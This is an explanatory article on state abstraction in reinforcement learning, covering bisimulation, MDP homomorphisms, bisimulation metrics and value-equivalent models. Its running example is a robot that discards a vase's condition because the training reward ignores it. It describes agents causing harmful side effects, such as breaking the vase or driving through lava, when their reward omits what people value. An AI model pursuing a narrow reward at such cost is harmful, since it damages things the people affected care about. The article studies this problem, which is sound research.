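# State abstractions learned from a reward, and the human values they can leave out

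## States, rewards and what it means to merge states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent usually works with a simplified picture of the world that treats many different situations as the same. In a large family of methods, the reward determines which differences the picture keeps. Such an agent may stop distinguishing things that people care about because its reward never depended on them.

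### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, the possible configurations of the world; a set of actions; a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to each action in each state; and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the reward or the next state. Abel (2020) notes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that when this condition fails, designers can usually fix it by including the last few steps in the state.

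A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all the rewards to come. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much.

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, whatever π recommends there, and follows π afterwards:

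Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Without the superscript, V and Q are the optimal values, meaning those of the best policy. An agent that knows the optimal Q-values can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Finding these values is a matter of repeating one operation, the Bellman update. It takes any guess V about the values of states and returns a new guess:

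new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

To evaluate one policy instead of searching for the best, we replace the maximum with an average over the actions that policy would take. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true values from any starting point. Value iteration, the standard planning algorithm for MDPs, repeats these updates until a stopping rule is met.

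### Mapping many states to one

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state. States that φ maps to the same abstract state form a block, and φ merges them. When the environment produces a state s, the agent learns and acts on φ(s) alone, so its policy must treat all the states in a block alike. If two merged states require different actions, no policy over blocks can be right in both.

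Abel's example is a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. A grid N cells wide and M cells long has N × M states, but the agent's sideways position does not affect the best action or the optimal value. An abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hallway has M states and loses nothing the agent needs to reach the exit.

To plan over blocks, the agent needs φ and also rewards and transition probabilities for the blocks. Abel computes these as weighted averages over the states in each block, with weights that add up to one. Suppose φ merges a single row of the hallway and leaves every other cell separate. A step forward from the merged row can then end in any of several cells, depending on which column the agent was in. The model doesn't track the column, so it treats each state's weight as the probability that the agent was there. It is wrong about individual journeys down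 the hallway but may still be good enough for finding the exit.

Methods differ in what they require merged states to have in common. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, contrasts schemes that merge states only if they yield the same immediate rewards and the same transition dynamics under every action (the condition behind bisimulation) with schemes that require only equal optimal Q-values. Both conditions depend on the reward, and neither accounts for other differences between states that might matter to someone.

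### Why agents compress at all

An agent with few states does not need to merge them. Lyle (2022) points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that such an agent can keep its value function in a lookup table, with one entry per state, and can expect to meet every state during training. But each additional yes-or-no fact about the world doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts make 1,048,576 states, and a camera image contains far more than twenty.

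Having more states takes more memory, but the need for more data is often the more pressing problem. R-Max is an early algorithm with guarantees on how quickly it learns. It starts with an optimistic guess about every pair of state and action, and replaces that guess with measured estimates only after trying the pair a set number of times. Doubling the number of states therefore doubles the number of pairs it has to try. An agent that merges two states can pool what it learned in both.

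The remaining reason is generalisation. In a large environment, a trained agent will meet states it has never seen, and it can behave sensibly in them only if it treats them like states it knows. Echchahed and Castro (2025) write in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too much information in the representation slows learning, while too little makes the optimal policy unreachable. In their example, a self-driving car's representation can leave out the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees, but it must keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians.

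That division depends on the task. Pedestrians belong on the list because driving well includes not hitting them. If the reward counted only minutes saved, and hitting pedestrians didn't slow the car down, keeping them in a compression tuned to that reward would be no more useful than keeping the trees. Abel requires an abstraction to be easy to find, speed up learning and leave near-optimal behaviour available. These requirements also depend on the task, because "near-optimal" is defined by whatever reward the MDP contains.

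### The reward in training and the reward people meant

So it matters which reward the MDP uses. The training reward R is the signal the agent learns from. The intended reward R_H would score outcomes the way the people concerned judge them. R_H is an idealisation, since nobody can write it down in full.

AI safety researchers have long worried that a reward can leave out things people value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room when a vase of water is in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that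 optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

Testing does not always reveal what a reward leaves out. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer named Alice writes a reward that sends a robot to a pot of gold and favours dirt paths. She does not think of lava, and none of the environments she has in mind contains it. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in all of them, so the omission only becomes apparent after deployment, when the robot encounters lava and drives through it.

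Researchers often make the distinction explicit so that they can measure it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, pairs the reward an agent sees with a separate performance function. In one environment, a box stands in the agent's way and the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal. The performance function also deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) assume a "true" reward that specifies the task completely, and judge their agents by how well they preserve the value attainable under it.

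The intended reward can favor some irreversible changes and penalize others. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but someone who asked for an omelette wants the eggs broken. Which differences between states matter therefore depends on what people want, and the transition function does not contain that information.

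### The vase example

Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path, and a slightly longer path goes around it. A version with six states is small enough to solve by hand.

The robot's location is A, B or G, where G is the goal, and the vase is intact or broken. At A the robot has two actions. "Short" takes it directly to G and breaks the vase if it is intact. "Long" takes it to B, where either action takes it to G, and neither step changes the vase. G is absorbing, meaning that the robot stays there and earns nothing more. A broken vase stays broken. The training reward is 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The intended reward is the same except that it subtracts 5 when the vase breaks.

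| State | Action | Next state | R | R_H | Q under R | Q under R_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | short | G, broken | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| A, intact | long | B, intact | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, broken | short | G, broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, broken | long | B, broken | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, intact | either | G, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, broken | either | G, broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
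| G, intact or broken | either | unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-values come from value iteration, starting with a value of 0 for every state. Under R, the first Bellman update gives all four states at A and B the value 1, and a second changes nothing, because the long route is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under R_H, the intact state at A needs two updates. In the first, short is worth −4 and long is worth 0, so the state's value stays at 0. The second uses B's new value of 1, which raises the value of long, and therefore of the state, to 0.9. Further updates don't change it.

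Under the training reward, the short route scores 0.1 more than the long one whether or not the vase is intact. Under the intended reward, the long route is better if the vase is intact, and the short route is better if it is already broken. This holds for any penalty above 0.1.

A robot that tracks all six states still breaks the vase if it learns only from R, so the reward causes the breakage even without an abstraction. The map φ keeps the location and drops the condition of the vase, which merges the six states into three blocks of two. A robot that trains on R loses no reward by using φ, but it no longer tracks whether the vase is broken, the one fact it would need if somebody later corrected the reward.

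### Where the abstraction sits

In the vase example, φ is a fixed map. Someone can write out its blocks, check them against any reward and see at once that φ leaves out the vase. Much of the theory concerns fixed maps because we can prove things about them.

Most modern agents have no such list. Their input passes through the layers of a neural network, and Lyle observes that one can read the network's internal features as a state abstraction and the remaining layers as the value function built on top of it. The output of φ is then a vector of real numbers. Two states seldom receive exactly the same vector, so merging becomes a matter of how close their vectors are, and later layers may or may not be able to use a small difference between them. Echchahed and Castro consider it a strength of a representation when neighbouring points have similar values, even if their raw inputs are far apart.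 The reward is not always the only signal that shapes the features. Lyle notes that it is sparse compared with the structure of the environment, and practitioners often add other prediction tasks to enrich the signal. Some methods learn the representation without the reward, from dynamics or visual features.

An abstraction can also be implicit in a model of the world that the agent uses for planning. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero encodes its observations into a hidden state, then rolls that state forward through imagined actions. Training adjusts the whole model to predict the reward, the value and the policy at each imagined step. Nobody specifies which states to merge, but the hidden state can leave out any detail that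 does not help with those predictions, because it does not have to match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation.

MuZero's hidden state can leave out an irrelevant vase, but nothing in the three prediction targets pushes it out, and some later versions add training losses that encourage the model to keep it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes two such losses. One penalises failure to reconstruct the observation, and the other penalises imagined hidden states that drift from the encodings of what really happened. It is less clear how much these losses change the agent's behaviour. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) compared MuZero with and without a reconstruction loss and found that the loss made the model slightly more accurate but did not make the agent's behaviour qualitatively different.

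## Bisimulation and homomorphisms: merging states that earn the same reward

The map φ in the vase example came from noticing in the table that the vase's condition never changed R or the robot's movements. Bisimulation turns that observation into a general rule that an algorithm can apply to any finite MDP without anyone inspecting the states.

### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the part of computer science that studies processes running side by side. Two states are equivalent if every move from either one has a matching move from the other, and the matching moves lead to equivalent states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) credits Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) with extending this definition to MDPs, where rewards must match too.

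A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every block C

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing in block C. The two states can lead to different next states, as long as they lead to the same blocks with the same probabilities. A grouping that gives every state its own block trivially qualifies. The useful grouping is the coarsest one that qualifies, meaning the one with the fewest blocks. Two states are bisimilar if this grouping puts them in the same block.

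Under this definition, testing whether two states belong together requires already knowing the blocks. Partition refinement therefore starts by assuming that all states are equivalent, then splits blocks wherever it finds a difference. The steps below apply it to the vase example with the training reward R.

1. All six states start in one block.
2. The algorithm compares rewards. The two A states earn 1 for short and 0 for long, the two B states earn 1 for either action, and the two G states earn 0. The single block splits into three, one for each location.
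3. It compares transitions between the new blocks. From both A states, short leads to the G block and long leads to the B block. Both B states lead to the G block, and both G states stay there. No block splits, so the algorithm stops.

The three blocks are those of φ. The vase has dropped out because it changed neither a reward nor a move between blocks.

Under the intended reward R_H, the second step separates the two A states, because Short earns −4 at A when the vase is intact and 1 when it is broken. The algorithm then finishes with four blocks. The B states stay merged, and so do the G states. R_H penalizes breaking the vase, which the robot can't do from B or G, so its rewards from those states don't depend on whether the vase is intact.

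Ferns and colleagues report that the procedure takes on the order of |A| × |S|³ operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. That is manageable for six states, but twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million states, which makes |S|³ about 10¹⁸. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had already adapted an algorithm for simplifying automata to work on a description in terms of variables, without listing the states one by one. Such an algorithm can remove a variable like "vase broken" in one step.

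Merging states in these ways does not reduce the training reward an agent can earn. Bisimilar states have the same optimal values, so an agent can solve the smaller problem and use the solution in the larger one.

### Keeping the causes of the reward

A feature can matter to a bisimulation even if the reward does not depend on it directly. For states made up of separate variables, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) prove in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that an abstraction is a bisimulation if it keeps the causal ancestors of the reward and drops everything else. These ancestors are the variables on which the reward directly depends, the variables that influence any of those at the next step, the variables that influence those in turn, and so on.

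Their example is CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the return also requires the velocities of both, because these determine where the cart and pole will be next.

A small change to the vase example shows how partition refinement detects such delayed effects. Suppose R also gave a small reward for every step the robot spends at G with the vase intact. Comparing rewards now separates the two G states, while the A states and the B states remain merged. In the next round the B states split, because one leads to G with an intact vase and the other to G with a broken one. The A states split a round later, because the long route now leads from each to a different B block. Each round extends the distinction one step further back from the reward, and all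 six states end up separate.

So the rule protects more than the features a designer writes into the reward. If glass from the vase punctured the robot's tyres and slowed its later deliveries, the vase would be a causal ancestor of the reward and the abstraction would have to keep it. The rule does not protect features that affect only people. The owner may be upset about the vase for years, but unless that changes something R measures, the vase has no causal path to the reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate bisimulation with a dishwashing robot that can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. By the same reasoning, the robot could ignore a flooded floor if the water did not interfere with the dishwashing.

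The theorem identifies a sufficient set of variables, but the coarsest bisimulation may keep less information. For example, if the reward depends on whether a card is red, the card's colour is an ancestor of the reward, so the theorem's abstraction distinguishes blue cards from green ones. Partition refinement would merge them as "not red", unless the two colours led to different rewards later.

### Relabelling actions

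Bisimulation compares two states one action at a time, matching actions by name. It therefore keeps two places in a maze separate if one requires a step east where the other requires a step north, even if they are otherwise alike.

An MDP homomorphism removes that restriction. In the definition that Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, use, it consists of a function f from the states of the original MDP to the states of a smaller one, together with a function g_s for each state s that renames the actions available there. The smaller MDP has rewards R′ and transitions P′, which must satisfy

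R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = the sum of P(s″ | s, a) over all states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

If no action changes its name, these are the two conditions for a bisimulation.

A robot moves through a maze of three by three cells with the goal in the north-east corner. It can step north, east, south or west, stays put if it hits a wall, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. The maze is symmetric about the diagonal from south-west to north-east. With fixed action names, partition refinement separates all nine cells. With relabelling, a step east from a cell below the diagonal can have the same name as a step north from the cell's mirror image, so three pairs of cells merge and six states remain. Ravindran and Barto use a symmetric grid of this kind and note that it does not shrink unless actions can change names from one state to another.

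They also prove that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP yields an optimal policy for the original. When several original actions map to the same action in the smaller MDP, the agent divides that action's probability equally among them.

That procedure can make the robot break a vase needlessly. Suppose a vase stands in the north-west corner, where it doesn't slow the robot down. The robot's cell and the vase's condition together give 18 states, which the homomorphism still reduces to six. From the south-west corner, north and east lead to the same merged state, so they share a name and the robot picks each half the time. If the plan for the small maze follows the outer wall, which is as short as any other route, the robot breaks the vase half the time. The mirror-image route past the south-east corner takes the same four steps and breaks nothing, but the small maze has only one outer route,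 so a planner working on it cannot choose between the two sides.

### Five levels of merging

Bisimulation requires merged states to match in everything that affects reward, including the results of bad actions. Weaker conditions are enough if the agent only needs to choose good actions. Abel describes five conditions, which Li, Walsh and Littman ordered from strictest to loosest in 2006. The table applies them to the vase example, treating "short" as the best action wherever the two actions are equally good.

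| What merged states must share | Blocks under R | Blocks under R_H |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and transitions between blocks (bisimulation) | 3 | 4 |
| Q-values under every policy | 3 | 4 |
| Optimal Q-values | 3 | 4 |
| The best action and its value | 2 | 3 |
| The best action | 1 | 2 |

Under R, the fourth condition merges A with B, because short is a best action in both and is worth 1 in both. The last condition merges all six states, since the robot can choose short in each of them without losing any reward. All five conditions drop the vase from the abstraction under R. Under R_H, all five keep the two A states apart, so in this example whether the abstraction keeps the vase depends on the choice of reward and not on the choice of condition.

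Any abstraction that meets one condition in the table also meets the ones below it. However, the first condition implies the second only for policies that act the same way in bisimilar states. A policy that acted well after one state and badly after a bisimilar one would give the two states different Q-values.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what an agent can safely do under each condition. Planning on the blocks gives an optimal policy under the first four. Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience, converges to an optimal policy under the first three. Under the fourth, it may never converge unless the agent's way of exploring stays fixed, although the policy it yields is still optimal. Under the last, both planning and Q-learning can fail to find an optimal policy.

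States with the same best action can have very different values. For example, the best action in each of two rooms might be to press a button, which gives a reward of 10 in one room and 1 in the other. If an abstraction merges the rooms, an agent in the corridor assigns the same value to both doors, so a bonus of 0.1 for choosing the door to the lower-reward room is enough to make the agent choose it.

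The fourth condition also discards how bad the rejected actions are. Walsh and colleagues show this in a grid world whose states include the agent's coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that the agent has no reason to take. An abstraction that preserves optimal Q-values keeps the colour, while one that preserves only the best action and its value drops it. Suppose a robot meets either a cheap vase, with a penalty of 0.2, or a priceless one, with a penalty of 5. The long route is best and worth 0.9 in both cases, so the fourth condition allows the robot to merge the two vases, even though it was trained on exactly the reward that people wanted. The robot behaves well until something blocks the long route. It then needs to know which vase is in front of it, but the merged state doesn't record this.

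### Measuring how nearly alike two states are

Exact bisimulation is fragile because designers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and two estimates of the same probability are rarely equal. Ferns and colleagues give a four-state example in which states s and t can reach a rewarding state v with probabilities p and q. Here s and t are bisimilar only if p equals q, however close the two probabilities are and however small the reward is.

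Their remedy is the bisimulation metric, which assigns a distance to every pair of states:

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T K(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, K is the Kantorovich distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) between the two distributions over next states. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, K is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state u to state v takes d(u, v) work. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms.

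Since d appears on both sides, the metric is a fixed point, which can be found by a method similar to value iteration. The method starts with all distances at zero, computes the right-hand side for every pair of states, puts the results back in and repeats. With c_T below 1, the changes shrink each round. At the fixed point, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

The metric is useful because it limits how far apart the values of two states can be. The optimal values of s and t differ by at most the largest difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected next value. If next values differ by no more than d, then the cost of moving the sand covers that second part. With weights of 1 and γ, which Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use, the result is

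|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

Ferns and colleagues require the weights to sum to at most 1 and suggest 1 − γ and γ. For γ = 0.9, these weights multiply every distance by 0.1 and change nothing else.

Suppose the designer of the vase robot adds a small penalty of 0.01 to the training reward for breaking the vase. Exact bisimulation is sensitive to a penalty of any size, so the two A states separate and there are four blocks. The distances below use weights of 1 and 0.9 and are shown next to those under the intended reward.

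| Pair of states | Distance under R with the 0.01 penalty | Distance under R_H |
|---|---|---|
| A intact, A broken | 0.01 | 5 |
| A intact, G | 0.99 | 4 |
| A broken, G | 1 | 1 |
| B, G | 1 | 1 |
| A intact, B | 1.9 | 5 |
| A broken, B | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B intact, B broken | 0 | 0 |
| G intact, G broken | 0 | 0 |

Every transition in the example is deterministic, so K is the distance between the two next states. When the robot takes the short route, the two A states differ by 0.01 in reward, and both lead to G with a broken vase, so K is 0.

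Ferns and colleagues suggest merging states whose distance falls within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, the two A states merge again, which returns the robot to three blocks. Under the intended reward, those two states are 5 apart, and no pair in the table is farther apart. The metric measures importance in units of training reward, so when a designer includes something people value but gives it too little weight, a modest tolerance removes it from the abstraction.

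With a larger penalty and a coarser tolerance, the abstraction itself can cause the robot to break the vase. If the penalty is 0.15, a robot that tracks all six states now goes round, because the short route is worth 0.85 and the long route 0.9. The two A states are 0.15 apart, so a tolerance of 0.2 merges them. If the robot meets both equally often, it values the short route at the average of 0.85 and 1, or 0.925, and so takes the short route through the intact vase. Compared with the long route, this loses 0.05 under the training reward and 4.9 under the intended one.

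Ravindran and Barto prove a limit on losses of this kind for approximate homomorphisms, in which the smaller MDP uses averages over merged states:

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × [ K_r + (γ / (1 − γ)) × δ × K_p / 2 ]

K_r is the largest gap between a state's own reward and the average for its block, K_p is the corresponding gap for transition probabilities, and δ is the range of rewards in the smaller MDP. In the case just described, K_r is 0.075 and K_p is zero, so the bound is 1.5, far above the actual loss of 0.05. Both the bound and the loss are measured in training reward. No bound of this form limits the loss under R_H, because R_H doesn't appear in it.

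Merging states whose distance is small can also discard causes of later rewards that exact bisimulation would keep. Each step of delay multiplies a difference by c_T. With c_T = 0.9, if the vase changes the reward by 1 but only after 50 steps, it adds 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to the distance. A tolerance of 0.05 drops that distinction, while partition refinement would keep it however long the delay.

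When states are merged approximately, s can be within the tolerance of t, and t within the tolerance of u, while s and u are too far apart to merge. The blocks therefore depend on where the grouping starts. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest MDP within a given tolerance of the original is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Finding the coarsest exact bisimulation, however, takes only polynomial time.

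### Training an encoder to match the distance

An agent that learns from camera images has no list of states over which to compute d. Deep bisimulation for control, a method from 2020, trains a neural network to arrange the images so that the distances between them approximate the metric. The network is an encoder φ that turns each image into a vector, and Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, give the quantity that training makes small:

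the average of ( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ − d(s, t) )² over pairs of observations s and t

In practice nobody knows d in advance, so training builds a target for it from the agent's own experience. Each training step draws two stored observations and encodes them. The target is the difference between their rewards plus a discounted distance between the next encodings that a learned transition model predicts for each. The step then adjusts the encoder slightly to bring the distance between the two current encodings closer to the target. Repeating this over many pairs replaces the fixed-point iteration. The encoder should end up placing images close together if they differ only in lighting or background, and far apart if they have different prospects for reward.

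Methods of this type usually replace the worst case over all actions with the average behaviour of the agent's current policy. The reward term becomes the difference between the average rewards that the policy earns in the two states, and the transition term changes in the same way. This is much easier to estimate from samples, but it leaves out actions the policy never takes. For example, a cautious robot that always takes the long route earns 0 at A and then 1 at B whether the vase is intact or broken, so the distance between the two A states is zero. This holds even if its reward is R_H, because the penalty is for an action it never takes. An encoder that matched this distance perfectly would map the two states to the same point, and the robot could no longer tell from its representation whether there was an intact vase to avoid.

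Sparse rewards cause trouble for these encoders. Liang and colleagues cite a bound on the largest distance between any two states:

largest distance ≤ (c_R / (1 − c_T)) × the largest difference in reward

If every reward the agent has received so far is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the target for every pair of observations shrinks towards zero. The shrinking reinforces itself because the encoder's own output feeds into the target. With c_T = 0.9, a distance of 1 becomes 0.9 after one full round of updating, 0.81 after two, and less than 0.01 after 44. All observations collapse towards a single point, including those of locations the agent will need to find the reward.

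Researchers treat the collapse as a defect because it lowers the agent's score. The same collapse happens to a feature like the vase even when rewards are frequent. Whether the vase is intact or broken makes no difference to the reward at any step, so nothing in R keeps the two versions of a scene separate, however long the agent trains on it.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of the metric change how it compares and weights rewards and how finely the agent groups states, but they all still rely on reward.

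In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that comparing average rewards can make two states look identical when the agent needs different actions in them. In their toy example, the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability in each state. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the rewarded action is different in the two states. The average reward is 0.5 in both, so the policy-based metric puts the states at distance zero. Their revised metric averages the absolute reward differences over every possible pair of actions, which gives a reward gap of 0.5. It also replaces the fixed balance between rewards and next states with a weight that the agent learns during training.

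In the vase example under R, if the robot chooses between short and long at random, the new gap between A intact and A broken is also 0.5. But the gap between A intact and itself is 0.5 too, because two independent choices in the same state can earn different rewards. The revised metric's positive distance therefore contains no information about the vase. Giving next states more weight and rewards less doesn't help either, since the distance between next states comes from later rewards.

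Zhang, Wang and their co-authors applied the revision to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and report a significant gain in performance. They tested it on nine visual control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three training runs each, and on three robot manipulation tasks from Meta-World. Three runs is few for methods whose results vary a lot between runs. A more important limitation here is that the benchmark score is the return on the task's own reward, so an encoder that had lost everything the reward leaves out could still get the top score.

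Liang and colleagues address the collapse. Their method, TEB, trains a second network to predict future rewards as a bell curve whose spread never falls to zero. The metric then compares random draws from these predictions instead of the actual rewards. Two draws almost always differ a little, so distances stay positive on average even where every reward is zero, and the encoder can still learn from them. The method also gives the agent a bonus for moving to states that are unusual by this metric. In tests on Meta-World and a set of two-dimensional mazes, it explored better than recent alternatives. But where rewards are absent, noise keeps the states apart. The predictor still learns from the training reward, and the noise need not be larger between an intact and a broken vase than between two views of the same vase.

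Tao and colleagues extend the metric to pairs of states from two different MDPs, with weights of 1 and γ as above, to bound how much an agent loses when it carries a policy from one problem to another. The extended metric can also compare the vase problem under R with the same problem under R_H, a use they don't discuss. The distance from each state to its own copy is then zero, except at A with the vase intact, where it is 5. That is the only state in which R and R_H give an action different rewards. Computing these distances requires R_H, and a designer who could supply R_H would train on it instead.

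Another line of work changes how finely an agent divides up its states while it learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, extends homomorphisms to soft groupings, in which a state belongs to several abstract states with different probabilities. Rosas splits the error in the agent's values into two parts:

error in value ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × (learning error + abstraction error)

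The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error is a distance based on differences in reward and in what happens next. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In small benchmark problems, the agent behaved nearly optimally with much less information about states and actions.

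The three blocks of the vase example have an abstraction error of zero under R, so the agent never has a reason to refine them. With the 0.01 penalty, the error is 0.01, and the agent starts to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one only after it has solved the rest of the problem to within about 0.01. The agent learns last the features that contribute little to the training reward, and doesn't learn them at all if it stops early.

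Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a new argument for merging more states. They study agents that train on small versions of a task and then face larger ones. In their example, an agent searches an infinite grid for a goal and learns only whether each step took it closer or further away. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much further away in testing. An agent that remembers positions has learned nothing about the distant ones, but one that reduces its history to eight directions of movement can find the goal from anywhere. Their analysis suggests that this kind of generalisation requires a small, finite set of abstract states.

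To allow such small sets, they weight differences in reward and transitions by how often the agent visits each state, whereas earlier bounds used the worst case. Large differences are then acceptable in states that the agent rarely visits. This is reasonable for average performance, but it gives little weight to rare events, even serious ones. If the robot came across an intact vase once every thousand steps, a difference of 5 in reward would count for 0.005, half as much as the 0.01 penalty in a state that it visited all the time.

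## Value-equivalent models: predicting value and nothing else

Bisimulation requires merged states to match in their rewards and in where they lead. A planning agent needs less, because it uses its model only to run Bellman updates. Any model that gives the correct results for those updates is enough, even if the states it predicts could never occur.

### Agreement on Bellman updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A model consists of a reward function and a transition function. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, let T_π v be the result of one Bellman update of v under π. Let T̃_π be the same update with a learned model's rewards and transitions in place of the true ones. The learned model is value equivalent to the environment, for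 a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in F

The two sets describe what the agent will use the model for. If F contains only the function that is 0 everywhere, the model has to get the rewards right but can predict any transitions. Adding a policy or a function can only remove models from the acceptable class, and it never removes the true model.

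Grimm and colleagues also work out how quickly the class shrinks. Suppose the agent already knows the rewards. If Π contains m policies and F contains k functions, and none of them is a combination of the others, the acceptable transition functions form a set with at most this many dimensions (numbers still free to vary):

|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

The vase example has 6 states and 2 actions. Two policies, "always short" and "always long", cover every action in every state, so m is 2. The bound is 60 with one function and falls by 12 with each new one. With six functions it reaches 0, and only the true transition function is left. In general, only the true model is left once Π covers every action in every state and combinations of the functions in F can produce any function of the state. If the agent's network is too small to represent the true model, then no model it can represent passes.

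Because φ keeps only the location, any value function that a robot using φ can represent gives the same value to two states that differ only in whether the vase is intact. Every such function is a weighted sum of three functions, each equal to 1 at one location and 0 elsewhere, so the robot never needs six. A model that predicts these three correctly must also predict the robot's next location correctly, but for each of the twelve pairs of state and action it can assign any probability to the vase being intact afterwards.

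The argument for accepting such models is that capacity is limited, and a small model that ignores the vase has more of it left for the route. Grimm and colleagues compared two kinds of model on two small test problems, a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object. They collected transitions with a random policy, then trained one kind to make those transitions as probable as possible and the other to be value equivalent. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better results throughout, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity most.

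### Proper value equivalence and the flipping vase

A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. Their test compares the values that result from repeating the update forever:

Ṽ^π = V^π for every π in Π

Many models can pass this test even when Π contains every policy. Any policy that is optimal in one of those models is also optimal in the environment. This also holds if Π contains only the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. It can fail if Π omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

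The models that pass can look strange. For the four-room grid, the researchers sampled one that moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. Its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value.

They also prove that if a state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, then a value-equivalent model can give y any behaviour. In the vase example, x is the robot's location and y is the condition of the vase. A model could move the robot correctly and predict the right rewards, but toss a coin after every step to decide whether the vase is intact. In this model, the vase can break even when the robot goes around it, and a broken vase can become intact again. Under R, the short route still has a value of 1 and the long one 0.9. The model even gives the correct value to policies that depend on the vase's condition, because the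 robot makes its only meaningful choice at A, before the first coin toss.

That changes if the robot starts one step earlier, in a hallway H where either action leads to A and earns no reward. The table gives the value of three policies from H with the vase intact. The last two columns use R_H for the rewards, with the same transitions.

| What the policy does at A | True value, R | Flipping model, R | True value, R_H | Flipping model, R_H |
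|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.9 | 0.9 | −3.6 | −1.35 |
| Always long | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Long if intact, short if broken | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.855 |

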